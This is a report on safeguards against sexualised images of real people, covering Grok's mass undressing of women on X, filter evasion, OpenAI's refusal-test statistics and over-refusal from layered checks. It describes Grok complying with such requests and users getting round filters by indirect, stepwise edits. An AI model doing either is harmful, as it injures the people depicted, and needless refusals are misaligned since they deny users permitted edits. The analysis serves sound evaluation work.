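Extra layers can also increase over-refusal. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate requests, together they stop nearly 3% (1 − 0.99³). If all three wrongly stop the same requests, the total stays at 1%. Developers therefore want checks that miss different abusive requests but wrongly stop the same legitimate ones, and they can't easily get both.

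### Why most flags can be wrong

A check can catch nearly all abusive requests and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If 100 of 100,000 requests are abusive, a check that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 abusive requests and 999 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive requests** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Other requests** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
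| **All requests** | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are correct, or about 9%. This share is low, even though the check isn't especially bad, because legitimate requests far outnumber abusive ones. Wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate requests produces about ten times as many flags as catching 95% of the abusive ones.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would be some 30 million images a week. An error rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. When OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards, they wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless content in the category for nudity and sexual content involving someone's likeness, although those tests came from people trying to find weaknesses and were probably harder than ordinary traffic.

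The share of flags that are correct depends as much on how many requests are abusive as on the check itself. If a tenth of requests were abusive, as they might be at a service known for undressing people, the same check would produce 9,500 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. A developer who tests a safeguard mostly on abusive requests can easily overestimate how well it will treat ordinary customers.

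The right response to a flag depends on how much it would harm an innocent user. Withholding one picture does little harm, so a flag that is right 9% of the time may be enough to justify it, but not nearly enough to justify closing an account or reporting someone to the police. Waiting for several flags helps if the errors are random, because an innocent user with a 1% chance of a flag per request would get three in a row only once in a million tries. But errors often recur for the same user. A shop that sells swimwear may set off the check with every picture it edits, and a rule that counts flags would wrongly class it as a persistent abuser. If the operator pays for a human reviewer, that person could correct the mistake in a minute.

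### Whom nudity classifiers flag

Nudity classifiers wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others, which matters when most flags are wrong. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, even when the women were going about ordinary daily activities. The classifiers also tended to make mistakes on pictures of younger people and people with lighter skin.

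*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes and found biases related to gender and artistic style. The paper also describes early nudity detection programs, which calculated the proportion of skin-coloured pixels in a picture. Their results depended on the lighting, the person's complexion and the limit the programmer chose. Newer classifiers learn from examples, but they still give different results for the same borderline pictures.

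Some detectors also make errors on easy pictures. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), which concerns attempts to make a trained model forget a concept such as nudity, tested a nudity detector on images chosen because the nudity in them was obvious. The detector's overall accuracy was between 68% and 73%, and it both missed nudity and raised false alarms. Researchers use such detectors to judge whether a model has stopped producing nudes, so the errors affect research findings as well as refusals. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* used a standard detector to compare how often an image generator exposed women and men. A higher rate for women could mean that the generator drew them in fewer clothes or that the detector flagged them too readily, and the paper acknowledges that such detectors tend to flag women more.

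The fact that most victims are women could justify stricter checks on edits that remove clothing from pictures of women. It doesn't justify flagging a woman in an everyday scene, which protects nobody and means that women meet more refusals than men when they edit their own photographs. False alarms also don't show whom a classifier fails to protect. A classifier could wrongly flag light-skinned women and also miss real nudity in pictures of dark-skinned women, and only a separate test for missed nudity would reveal the second error.

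The evidence of bias comes mainly from classifiers that are older and simpler than the reasoning models in current systems. The reasoning models may be less biased, since they can take more of the scene into account. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because OpenAI's Images 2.5 card breaks its results down by policy area but not by the gender or skin tone of the people shown.

### Sora 2's restrictions on real people

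The checks so far all judge what a user wants to do with a photograph, but a generator can also restrict which photographs users upload. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, along with all video uploads, according to the system card. It also blocked text requests for videos of public figures. Sora was to show real people only if they had opted in through a feature called cameos, which captured a user's appearance and voice.

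According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people could control who used their cameo and could see, delete or report any video that included them, including other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI also kept additional classifiers for nudity and "racy output" in videos of real people, even when those people had consented to appear. The company later offered stricter settings that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

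With this design, a classifier only has to estimate whether an upload shows a realistic person, which is easier than judging from the pixels whether that person agreed to an edit. It would stop the man with the photograph of his colleague at the upload, whatever he planned to ask for, so the outcome wouldn't depend on anyone's view of swimwear. It would also stop someone who wants to animate a family photograph. The classifier could still make mistakes, such as taking a photograph for a painting.

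Opt-in consent also doesn't settle who decides for people who can't opt in, such as the dead. In 2025, OpenAI temporarily blocked Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of him, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the upload rule and instead relied on users to attest to consent. It set stricter limits on videos made from these uploads than on those made with cameos (which it had renamed "characters"), and still stricter limits on pictures of children and anyone who looked young. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing Sora. OpenAI's stated reasons were a shortage of computing power and a narrower business focus, both unrelated to likenesses. The website and app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's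 *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said outside developers' access would end on 24 September.

The full restriction therefore lasted less than six months, and the version with attestation lasted about five weeks. Neither period was long enough to learn whether people would have kept registering their likeness, or how many would have lied about having someone's consent. But Sora quickly reached the top of Apple's app store, which shows that a large developer could launch a popular product without letting people freely upload photographs of others.

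### Watermarks and "made with AI" labels

Developers also mark the pictures their systems produce. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses two methods. One is C2PA metadata (named after the industry coalition behind it), a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The signature is tied to a hash of the picture's pixels, so the record no longer matches if someone alters the picture without updating the record. But the record is stored separately from the pixels and is easy to lose. The other method is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind that is invisible to the eye but readable by a matching detector. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it is more likely to survive cropping or a filter.

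A platform that finds either mark can attach a public label such as "made with AI". The mark and the label can help investigators find out which system produced a picture, but they don't stop anyone from making one. OpenAI kept internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. Many Sora videos also carried a visible, moving watermark with the creator's name, which might deter someone who expected to stay anonymous.

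In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, considered whether a label would be enough. One of its two cases concerned an Instagram picture of a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and closed the appeal the same way. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

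The Board applies a human rights standard that requires a restriction on expression to be the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose. A label is less intrusive than removal, and the Board had recommended labels in an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, where the concern was that viewers would be misled. It decided that a label would fail here because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the picture, whether or not they think it is real. The account's followers would have learned nothing new from a label, since the caption already carried hashtags indicating that the picture was made with AI, and the account described itself as posting only AI-generated images of Indian women.

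Qiwei and colleagues add that labelling can create a bad incentive. If a platform mainly requires users to disclose AI content, someone who posts a sexualised picture of a real woman may escape any penalty by labelling it correctly. They recommend that platforms use detection behind the scenes, and hide a sexualised picture of a real person or send it for review if it shows signs of AI generation.

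The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned an eight-second Instagram video that, according to a user who reported it, impersonated a friend of theirs. Meta left it up for adults because it saw no sign that the woman was a real person, as she had not reported the video herself. She had already closed her account. The Board overruled Meta and repeated that a label would not be enough. It still urged Meta to adopt C2PA records at scale, because they can provide evidence that a sexualised video is synthetic. Meta was not yet detecting such metadata in videos at scale when the video appeared.

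In 2024 the Board proposed that Meta treat AI manipulation as one sign that the person pictured had not consented, and accepted that Meta would occasionally remove a picture whose subject had agreed to it. It declined to recommend that Meta presume all intimate imagery non-consensual, because the company's automated tools would then remove too much permitted content. Two years later it considered an opt-in system that would search sexualised posts for a person's face, but rejected it because of facial recognition's problems with privacy, surveillance and bias.

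## What did the Grok episode show about safeguards?

In the last days of 2025, people on X began using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, in public and in very large numbers. X restricted the feature twice within three weeks. Because Grok posted its pictures openly, outsiders could count them, which they can't do when a chatbot shows its pictures only to the person who asked. This left an unusually detailed public record of what happened when a weakly guarded image generator reached a mass audience, and of what changed when X tightened the rules.

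### Three weeks on X

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's own website a "Spicy Mode" that could produce adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. In December xAI opened image generation and editing to all users of X, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

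Virginia also alleges that Grok's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, included an instruction to "assume good intent". A photograph can't show whether the person in it consented, so a model following that instruction would assume they had.

Requests to undress people grew during December. On the 31st, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their figures came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X.

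An early post from the Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026) quoted on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. X then limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers, on 9 January according to AI Forensics or 8 January according to Conger and colleagues. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The new policy included a block by location, which PBS reported applied only where such pictures are illegal. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries were investigating.

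### Counting the pictures

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, provided the first large count. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. Bouchaud then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to classify whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A check that small can rule out a gross error, but its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for a share near 50%.

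The model also classified about 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

The minimal attire category is broader than NCII, since it would include an invented swimwear model or a woman who had asked for a picture of herself at the beach. Another of Bouchaud's samples suggests that people seldom used Grok on their own posts. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the same period, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. This is indirect evidence about consent, because the sample covers every kind of request, and perhaps only a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

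Conger and colleagues used a larger sample and counted only images of women. They ran two models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January, one to identify images containing women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

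The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 or 9 January (sources differ on the end date). The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from that period and, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its definition covered sexual positions, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual, and it applied to men and children as well as women. The estimate applies the 65% share to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period, a total given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Staff checked by hand that the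 people in those 101 images were clearly minors, according to Red Hot Cyber.

With a sample of 20,000 images, chance could move the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. Chance has a proportionally larger effect on the smaller estimate, which is based on only 101 images and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For the larger estimate, mistakes by the classifier matter more than chance. The Center reported an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines how many of the classifier's flags were right with how many of the sexualised images it found. It is not clear from the score whether the remaining errors push the total up or down.

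The 41% and 65% figures are also more compatible than they look. The Independent, in an article republished by Newswav, put the Center's figure for women at almost two million, close to the New York Times estimate. The two teams used different samples and classifiers but reached similar numbers, which is a good reason to trust the order of magnitude. Neither team established who had consented, so both counted sexualised images, most of which were probably non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

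Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison is loose, since the forum's figure counts videos and many of Grok's pictures were milder than anything on such a forum.

### After the January block

Fontana and colleagues started collecting Grok's public conversations on 19 February, five weeks after X announced the block, so every image they found had got past it. X had rejected their application for research access in late 2025, so they gathered about two million conversations through ten accounts of their own.

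They counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one, which is a stricter test than whether the person pictured wore minimal attire. Their model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 image conversations they analysed, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of those, or 3.05% of all the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the photograph. Excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%.

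The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only those 57 cases, and the real uncertainty is wider. One annotator made all the final decisions, to spare others from looking at the images. Three of the researchers separately labelled a trial set of 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. The annotator judged 42% of the model's flags to be wrong, which illustrates how hard it is to detect rare abuse automatically.

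People clearly didn't have to be famous to be targeted, but who the targets were is the least certain result. The model labelled 22.7% of them as private individuals, but when the researchers checked its labels for public role, only 52% were correct. Human annotators also struggled to tell a private person from a minor content creator. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7% as conservative because some people in the other categories were probably private, though the model could also have wrongly labelled others as private. In Bouchaud's earlier sample, which wasn't limited to sexualised images, Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images.

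### Why the percentages can't be compared

Listed in order of date, the results seem to show an enormous fall:

| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 or 9 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% of 20,000 images |
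| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 525,000 images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests for NCII that Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

Only Bouchaud and the later AI Forensics brief used the same measure. Bouchaud and the Center would count a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, but Fontana and colleagues would not. Fontana and colleagues would count a clothed woman whom Grok had placed in a sexual pose, as would the Center, but Bouchaud would not. The units also differ, and a single conversation can contain several images. The first and last rows therefore don't show that abuse fell by a factor of 18.

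The 3% also doesn't measure how often abusive requests succeed, because Fontana and colleagues analysed only conversations in which Grok had made an image. Requests that Grok refused outright don't appear. Suppose that Grok had refused all but 1,526 of the people who asked for NCII. The safeguard would be poor if 2,000 people had asked and quite good if 150,000 had, but the study would report 3% in both cases.

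A percentage also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. If the rate stayed at 3%, there would be far more victims in a week when Grok made millions of images than in a week when it made few.

### Did the safeguards cause the fall?

Three things changed in January: who could use the feature, how much attention it was getting, and which requests Grok would fulfil. To separate their effects, write the number of sexualised pictures of real people as

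*N* × *s* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of image requests, *s* is the share that ask for such a picture, and *c* is the share of those that Grok fulfils. Requiring a subscription reduces *N* and may change *s*. Publicity can raise both, and they fall again when people lose interest. A filter works on *c*. People who watch Grok's public replies see only the product of the three, whereas xAI could estimate each from its logs.

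In AI Forensics' figures, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. A drop in the number of requests can't explain this alone, because fewer requests of the same kind would have produced fewer images but the same share in minimal attire. But the subscription limit could have changed the share by changing who was making requests. Verified accounts, which X gives to paying users, made 22% of Grok's images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards.

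Suppose that verified users kept asking for the same things. For the change of users to explain the whole fall, fewer than 10% of their December images could have shown minimal attire. The share among everyone else would then have had to be at least

(53 − 0.22 × 10) / 0.78 ≈ 65%.

Such a large difference between subscribers and other users would be surprising, and anyone with the December data could check for it by splitting the images by account type. But verified users may have changed what they asked for. By mid-January newspapers and regulators were paying attention, and some users may have moved to Grok's website, where they didn't need to pay.

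Most of the fall happened before 14 January, so that day's announcement is unlikely to explain it. AI Forensics infers that X had already put some safeguards in place, which is plausible because a company can switch on a filter before announcing it.

How Grok treated particular requests is better evidence of filtering. Conger and colleagues found that, after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in some other close-fitting clothes. Neither the subscription limit nor fading interest can explain why a request that used to work would fail for people who still have access. Filtering therefore probably had some effect, but the public figures can't show how much.

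The block by location might have allowed a cleaner test. Users in countries with and without the block faced the same subscription rule and much the same publicity, so comparing their images over the same days would have helped to isolate the block's effect. The comparison would have been harder partly because X's data on account locations is often missing or unreliable.

Fontana and colleagues found evidence that the block was incomplete, although they can't say whether abuse rose or fell because they have no sample from before January. About 640 of the confirmed conversations involved removing clothes or adding nudity, well beyond the bikini edits that X said it had stopped. The cases were also spread over the whole five weeks. On most days they made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%.

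### Checking the whole conversation

The requests that Fontana and colleagues found were often unremarkable when read alone. Most involved changes of clothing or pose, and 28.4% involved swapping in a particular costume, typically by giving Grok a second picture to copy. Another 25.5% added props or effects such as wetness, 14.7% changed the fabric, for example by making it transparent, and 10.3% enlarged a part of the body. Only 5.2% replaced someone's clothes with swimwear, the edit that X's announcement had named. That figure may be low because the block worked on bikinis, since refused requests are missing from the sample.

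Fontana and colleagues argue that a safeguard should consider the whole exchange: the original post and its photograph, any reference picture, each request, and the image that Grok is about to publish. A request to "use this outfit" can't be judged without seeing the outfit. If each of five edits exposes slightly more of a woman's body, a check that compares each new image only with the previous one will find only small changes. The latest image has to be compared with the original photograph to detect the large change overall.

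The argument is sound, but the paper doesn't measure how often people worked in steps. Fontana and colleagues report that 75% of the conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, but a single request can include several kinds. Their categories also overlap, so a request to replace a dress with a bikini could count as a sexualised outfit, as more revealing clothing and as swimwear. The share of cases that only a conversation-level check would catch could therefore be much lower than 75%.

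An easier approach is to block common phrases. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected about 1,600 image requests made to Grok during one hour on 7 January. Of the requests aimed at women, 98% were sexualised, compared with 66% of those aimed at men. Requests aimed at men were more often meant to humiliate. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, so CIR concluded that X could quickly stop much of the abuse by moderating key phrases. But CIR had used keywords to find the requests, so its sample was bound to contain a lot of repetition. Blocking phrases was probably worth doing in the first week of January, when many people were copying one another, but it would do little about requests whose meaning depends on an attached picture.

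Conversation-level checks are harder on X because several strangers may write in one thread. If one of them asks for a sexual edit, the system shouldn't refuse the next person's request to brighten the background. It has to track who asked for what and still detect when two people build on each other's edits.

The record of individual users matters too. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2%, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of all cases. If X had detected each user's first case and immediately suspended the account, it would have prevented 687 cases (857 − 170), or 45%. The true effect might be larger, because the sample included only some of each person's activity, or smaller, because some people would have opened new accounts.

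Critics objected that the subscription limit turned abuse into a paid feature. CIR agreed, but pointed out that the limit also gave X billing details for most of the people responsible, which makes a ban harder to evade. Repeat users were still active in February and March, which suggests that X wasn't making full use of those details.

### Grok's own website and app

The measurements so far cover only what happened in public on X. The January restrictions applied to the Grok account there, but not to Grok's website or standalone app, where people could make images in private. When CIR looked at the website that month, it found no login requirement and an age check that consisted of ticking a box. A CIR employee used the site to alter a childhood photograph of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini.

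AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations users had with Grok outside X. The overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity, and some depicted politicians or people who appeared to be minors. The sample can't be representative of how people use Grok, since most such conversations are private, but it shows that Grok's website would produce far more explicit material than Grok's account on X. In late January, Ashley St. Clair, a writer suing xAI over sexualised images of herself, said people were still making such images on the app and website (Fortune, 2026). Reuters found in early February that Grok would still make them, according to Social Media Today.

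A safeguard in one place can move people to another. Some of those who stopped asking on X may have lost interest, and others may have gone to the website, where no outsider could count them. The falling figures on X therefore can't show how much the total fell. But the restrictions on X probably reduced harm even where they only moved the requests, because a picture that someone makes privately reaches fewer people than one that appears automatically beneath the victim's own post.

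Grok's website had also tightened its filters by mid-2026. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to creations on Grok.com and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of real women, some of them photorealistic, according to IBTimes UK. The site hides the date of each creation, so it is unclear how many were made after the latest filters were added. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which is decent evidence that the filters were working, because it suggests that these users were still making requests and being refused. IBTimes UK also reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests WIRED tried on them, while Gemini gave mixed results.

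### xAI's account, and Grok today

xAI has consistently blamed users. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and xAI's terms hold users responsible for what they generate. In July the company went further and sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported.

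X's safety team issued the company's latest statement on 23 November 2026, the day that Virginia and Oregon sued. The team said that those responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that X had promptly tightened its protections, which it said are now "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

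The claim that users circumvented Grok's safeguards fits some periods better than others. AI Forensics found that in December Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users didn't need to get round anything. By June, WIRED was finding people who avoided explicit wording to get past the filters. Users are responsible for what they ask for in either case, but it is hardly circumvention when the product does what the request plainly described.

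The promise is also narrower than it may sound. It covers "explicit" images, and X did not say whether these include the swimwear and sexualised poses that made up much of the abuse, although xAI's August policy arguably covers them. The phrase "designed to refuse" describes an intention, without indicating how often it succeeds. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was franker with investors, acknowledging in a May filing that Grok's more permissive modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

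The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its findings in June. X and xAI told the Office that they were taking all reasonable steps against NCII, and described technical changes meant to stop users from altering the clothing in photographs. The Office accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but concluded that they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

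More recent evidence is limited. Fontana and colleagues stopped collecting data in March, so their 3% figure doesn't reflect the changes xAI has made since. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) says Virginia reported that its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November. Grok is very probably harder to misuse than it was in the first week of January, when it refused almost no requests for sexualised images of real people. Measuring how much harder would require xAI to publish how many such requests Grok now receives and how many it refuses, on X and on its own website and app.

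## How do developers measure whether their refusals work?

A developer can test its safeguards by sending requests they should block and counting how many get through. OpenAI publishes the results of such tests in the system cards for its image generators. For the September card on ChatGPT Images 2.5, it tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, alongside the older Images 2.0. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), so the September results don't cover its newest image generator.

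### Three ways a test request can end

OpenAI designed a fixed set of requests to make the system break its rules on sexual content, violence, hate and other subjects. It tested the whole system, including the checks around the model, and an automated evaluation sorted the results into three outcomes:

- The system makes a picture that follows the rules.
- A check stops the request or the picture, and the user sees nothing.
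- The system makes a picture that breaks the rules, and no check catches it.

The unsafe-shown rate is the share of requests that end with a rule-breaking picture reaching the user. Across all subjects it was 1.09% for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

Testing with deliberately difficult requests is an efficient way to find weaknesses, because failures may be very rare in ordinary use. If one in every 20 million pictures were an abusive image that the generator should have refused to make, checking a million random pictures would give about a 5% chance of finding one.

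The unsafe-shown rate combines how often the model makes a rule-breaking picture with how often the checks miss one. For OpenAI's April tests of Images 2.0, multiplying the two gives nearly the same result in standard and thinking mode:

Standard mode: 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 0.9%

Thinking mode: 0.067 × 0.125 ≈ 0.8%

The model made far fewer rule-breaking pictures in thinking mode than in standard mode, but the checks missed a larger share of them. If someone found a way past the checks, standard mode would show a rule-breaking picture in 22% of the tests, and thinking mode in about 7%.

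Protection against sexual content depends heavily on the checks. In the September tests, the checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual requests to Sunburst. Only 10.4% ended in a safe picture, compared with 77.0% of requests on all subjects. The checks blocked some requests before the model had drawn anything, so nobody knows how many of the blocked requests would have led to pictures that broke the rules.

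### One failure in 193 requests

The percentages in this table are OpenAI's results for sexual content. The failure counts and the ranges are inferences from them.

| | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Probable failures | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1 of 193 | 0.01–2.9% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 2 of 193 | 0.1–3.7% |
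| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 4 of 193 | 0.6–5.2% |

At face value, Sunburst shows a quarter as many unsafe sexual images as Images 2.0. The reliability of that comparison depends on the number of requests, which OpenAI doesn't give for each subject, but the percentages narrow it down. One failure rounds to 0.52% only with 191 to 194 requests, and four failures round to 2.07% only with 193. All nine percentages fit that number. It is the smallest possible number, but 386 requests with twice as many failures would also fit, and would make the ranges narrower.

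If it is right, the whole improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst comes down to three pictures. To see how little one failure in 193 establishes, let *q* be the true failure rate on requests like these. The upper end of the range is the value of *q* at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)¹⁹³ + 193 × *q* × (1 − *q*)¹⁹² = 0.025

The left side adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 0.029, or 2.9%, so Sunburst's true failure rate could be more than five times the published one. Even with no failures in 193 requests, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%. To show by the same method that the rate was below 0.1%, OpenAI would need about 3,700 requests with no failures.

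OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two systems given the same requests, to check whether the differences between models could be due to chance. The test ignores requests on which both systems did equally well or badly, and calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven on the rest. If Sunburst's only failure was on a request that Images 2.0 also failed, the two differed on three requests, and Sunburst did better on all three. Three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25), which is above OpenAI's 5% threshold, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

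Even if Sunburst had let nothing through, the figure would have been 12.5% (2 × 0.5⁴). The older model had only four failures, so the test could not have confirmed an improvement in this row however good the new model was. None of the differences in unsafe images shown reached the threshold in any other subject either. OpenAI describes the new models as generally "on par with or better than" the old one. The data fit that description, but for sexual content they would also fit a new model that was slightly worse.

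Running the same requests several times would help a little, because it reduces the effect of chance in generation. OpenAI did this in April, when the first run in thinking mode produced too few rule-breaking pictures to measure how well the checks caught them. But repetition doesn't add new kinds of request, so it wouldn't reveal a weakness that none of the 193 requests tests.

### Who decides that a picture is unsafe

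The result also depends on the grader. In April, OpenAI had an automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. Images 2.0 in standard mode had an unsafe-shown rate of 0.87%. In September, when the same model was the baseline for Images 2.5, its rate was 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have changed the requests, the grader or the safeguards around the older model, and any of these could change the rate without ordinary users noticing. Only rates within the same card can therefore be compared safely.

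With so few failures, even a couple of grading errors can change the failure rate substantially. If the set had 193 requests, about 20 of them led Sunburst to produce pictures that the grader accepted as safe. If two of those pictures broke the rules, Sunburst's failures would rise from one to three, and its failure rate to about 1.6%. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors. It could have people check these pictures in a few minutes to see whether the grader missed any violations.

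Human reviewers would help less if the problem were the policy itself. OpenAI's list of banned sexual content doesn't mention swimwear, so the safeguards might allow a bikini edit of a stranger's photograph and the grader might count it as safe. The 0.52% is the rate at which Sunburst broke OpenAI's rules as the grader applied them, and the rate under a broader definition could be considerably higher.

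The three outcomes also give a developer no reason to avoid over-refusal. A system that blocked every request would have an unsafe-shown rate of zero, and the September card has no test of harmless requests that would reveal the over-refusal. More blocking may not mean better protection, either. Flare blocked a smaller share of the sexual requests than Images 2.0 did but showed fewer unsafe pictures, because it responded with a safe picture more often.

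### From test requests to real users

OpenAI says people create 4 billion images a week with its models. If one in 100,000 involved an attempt like those in the test's sexual category, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, and about 200 of them would succeed at Sunburst's rate of 0.52%.

Given the range for the true rate, the estimate of 200 could be anywhere from about 5 to about 1,100. It depends just as much on the assumed share of attempts. If that share were one in a million, the estimate would fall from 200 to 20. Only OpenAI has the records needed to estimate the share. The 4 billion also counts images, not requests, so the calculation gives only a rough sense of scale. Still, it shows why a rate that sounds negligible can mean many victims.

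OpenAI warns in its cards that its test requests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the failure rate among real users could be higher or lower than in the tests. Many people who want a sexualised picture of someone probably ask for it bluntly, as most did with Grok in December. Blunt requests should be easier to stop than ones OpenAI designed to be difficult, which would make the real rate lower.

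On the other hand, a real user can try again. If every attempt had a separate 0.52% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0052)¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

In practice, attempts aren't independent. Some requests will fail every time, so persistence helps less than the formula suggests. But people also learn from refusals, change their wording and can share what works, all of which make persistence more useful. Suspending accounts after repeated attempts would limit this, but the published rates don't include the effect of suspensions.

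A fixed set of test requests also becomes less useful over time. OpenAI needs one to compare two models fairly. Otherwise, the newer model might look better only because it faced easier requests. But a developer that uses the same set for every release will tend to fix the failures it finds there, so the score can improve faster than the protection does. The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep a second set hidden from the people building the safeguards, and replace it regularly.

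### Where requests about real people are counted

The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones, so it could include both a request for a nude of a fictional character and a request to undress a classmate.

OpenAI does mention real people in a footnote to a different category, "Other", which covers "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its rules) and "image-based requests". A request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph is sexual, compromises a real person and is based on an image, so it could reasonably go in either category. OpenAI also lists a category called "Abuse" but doesn't define it. It says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the table has no row for them.

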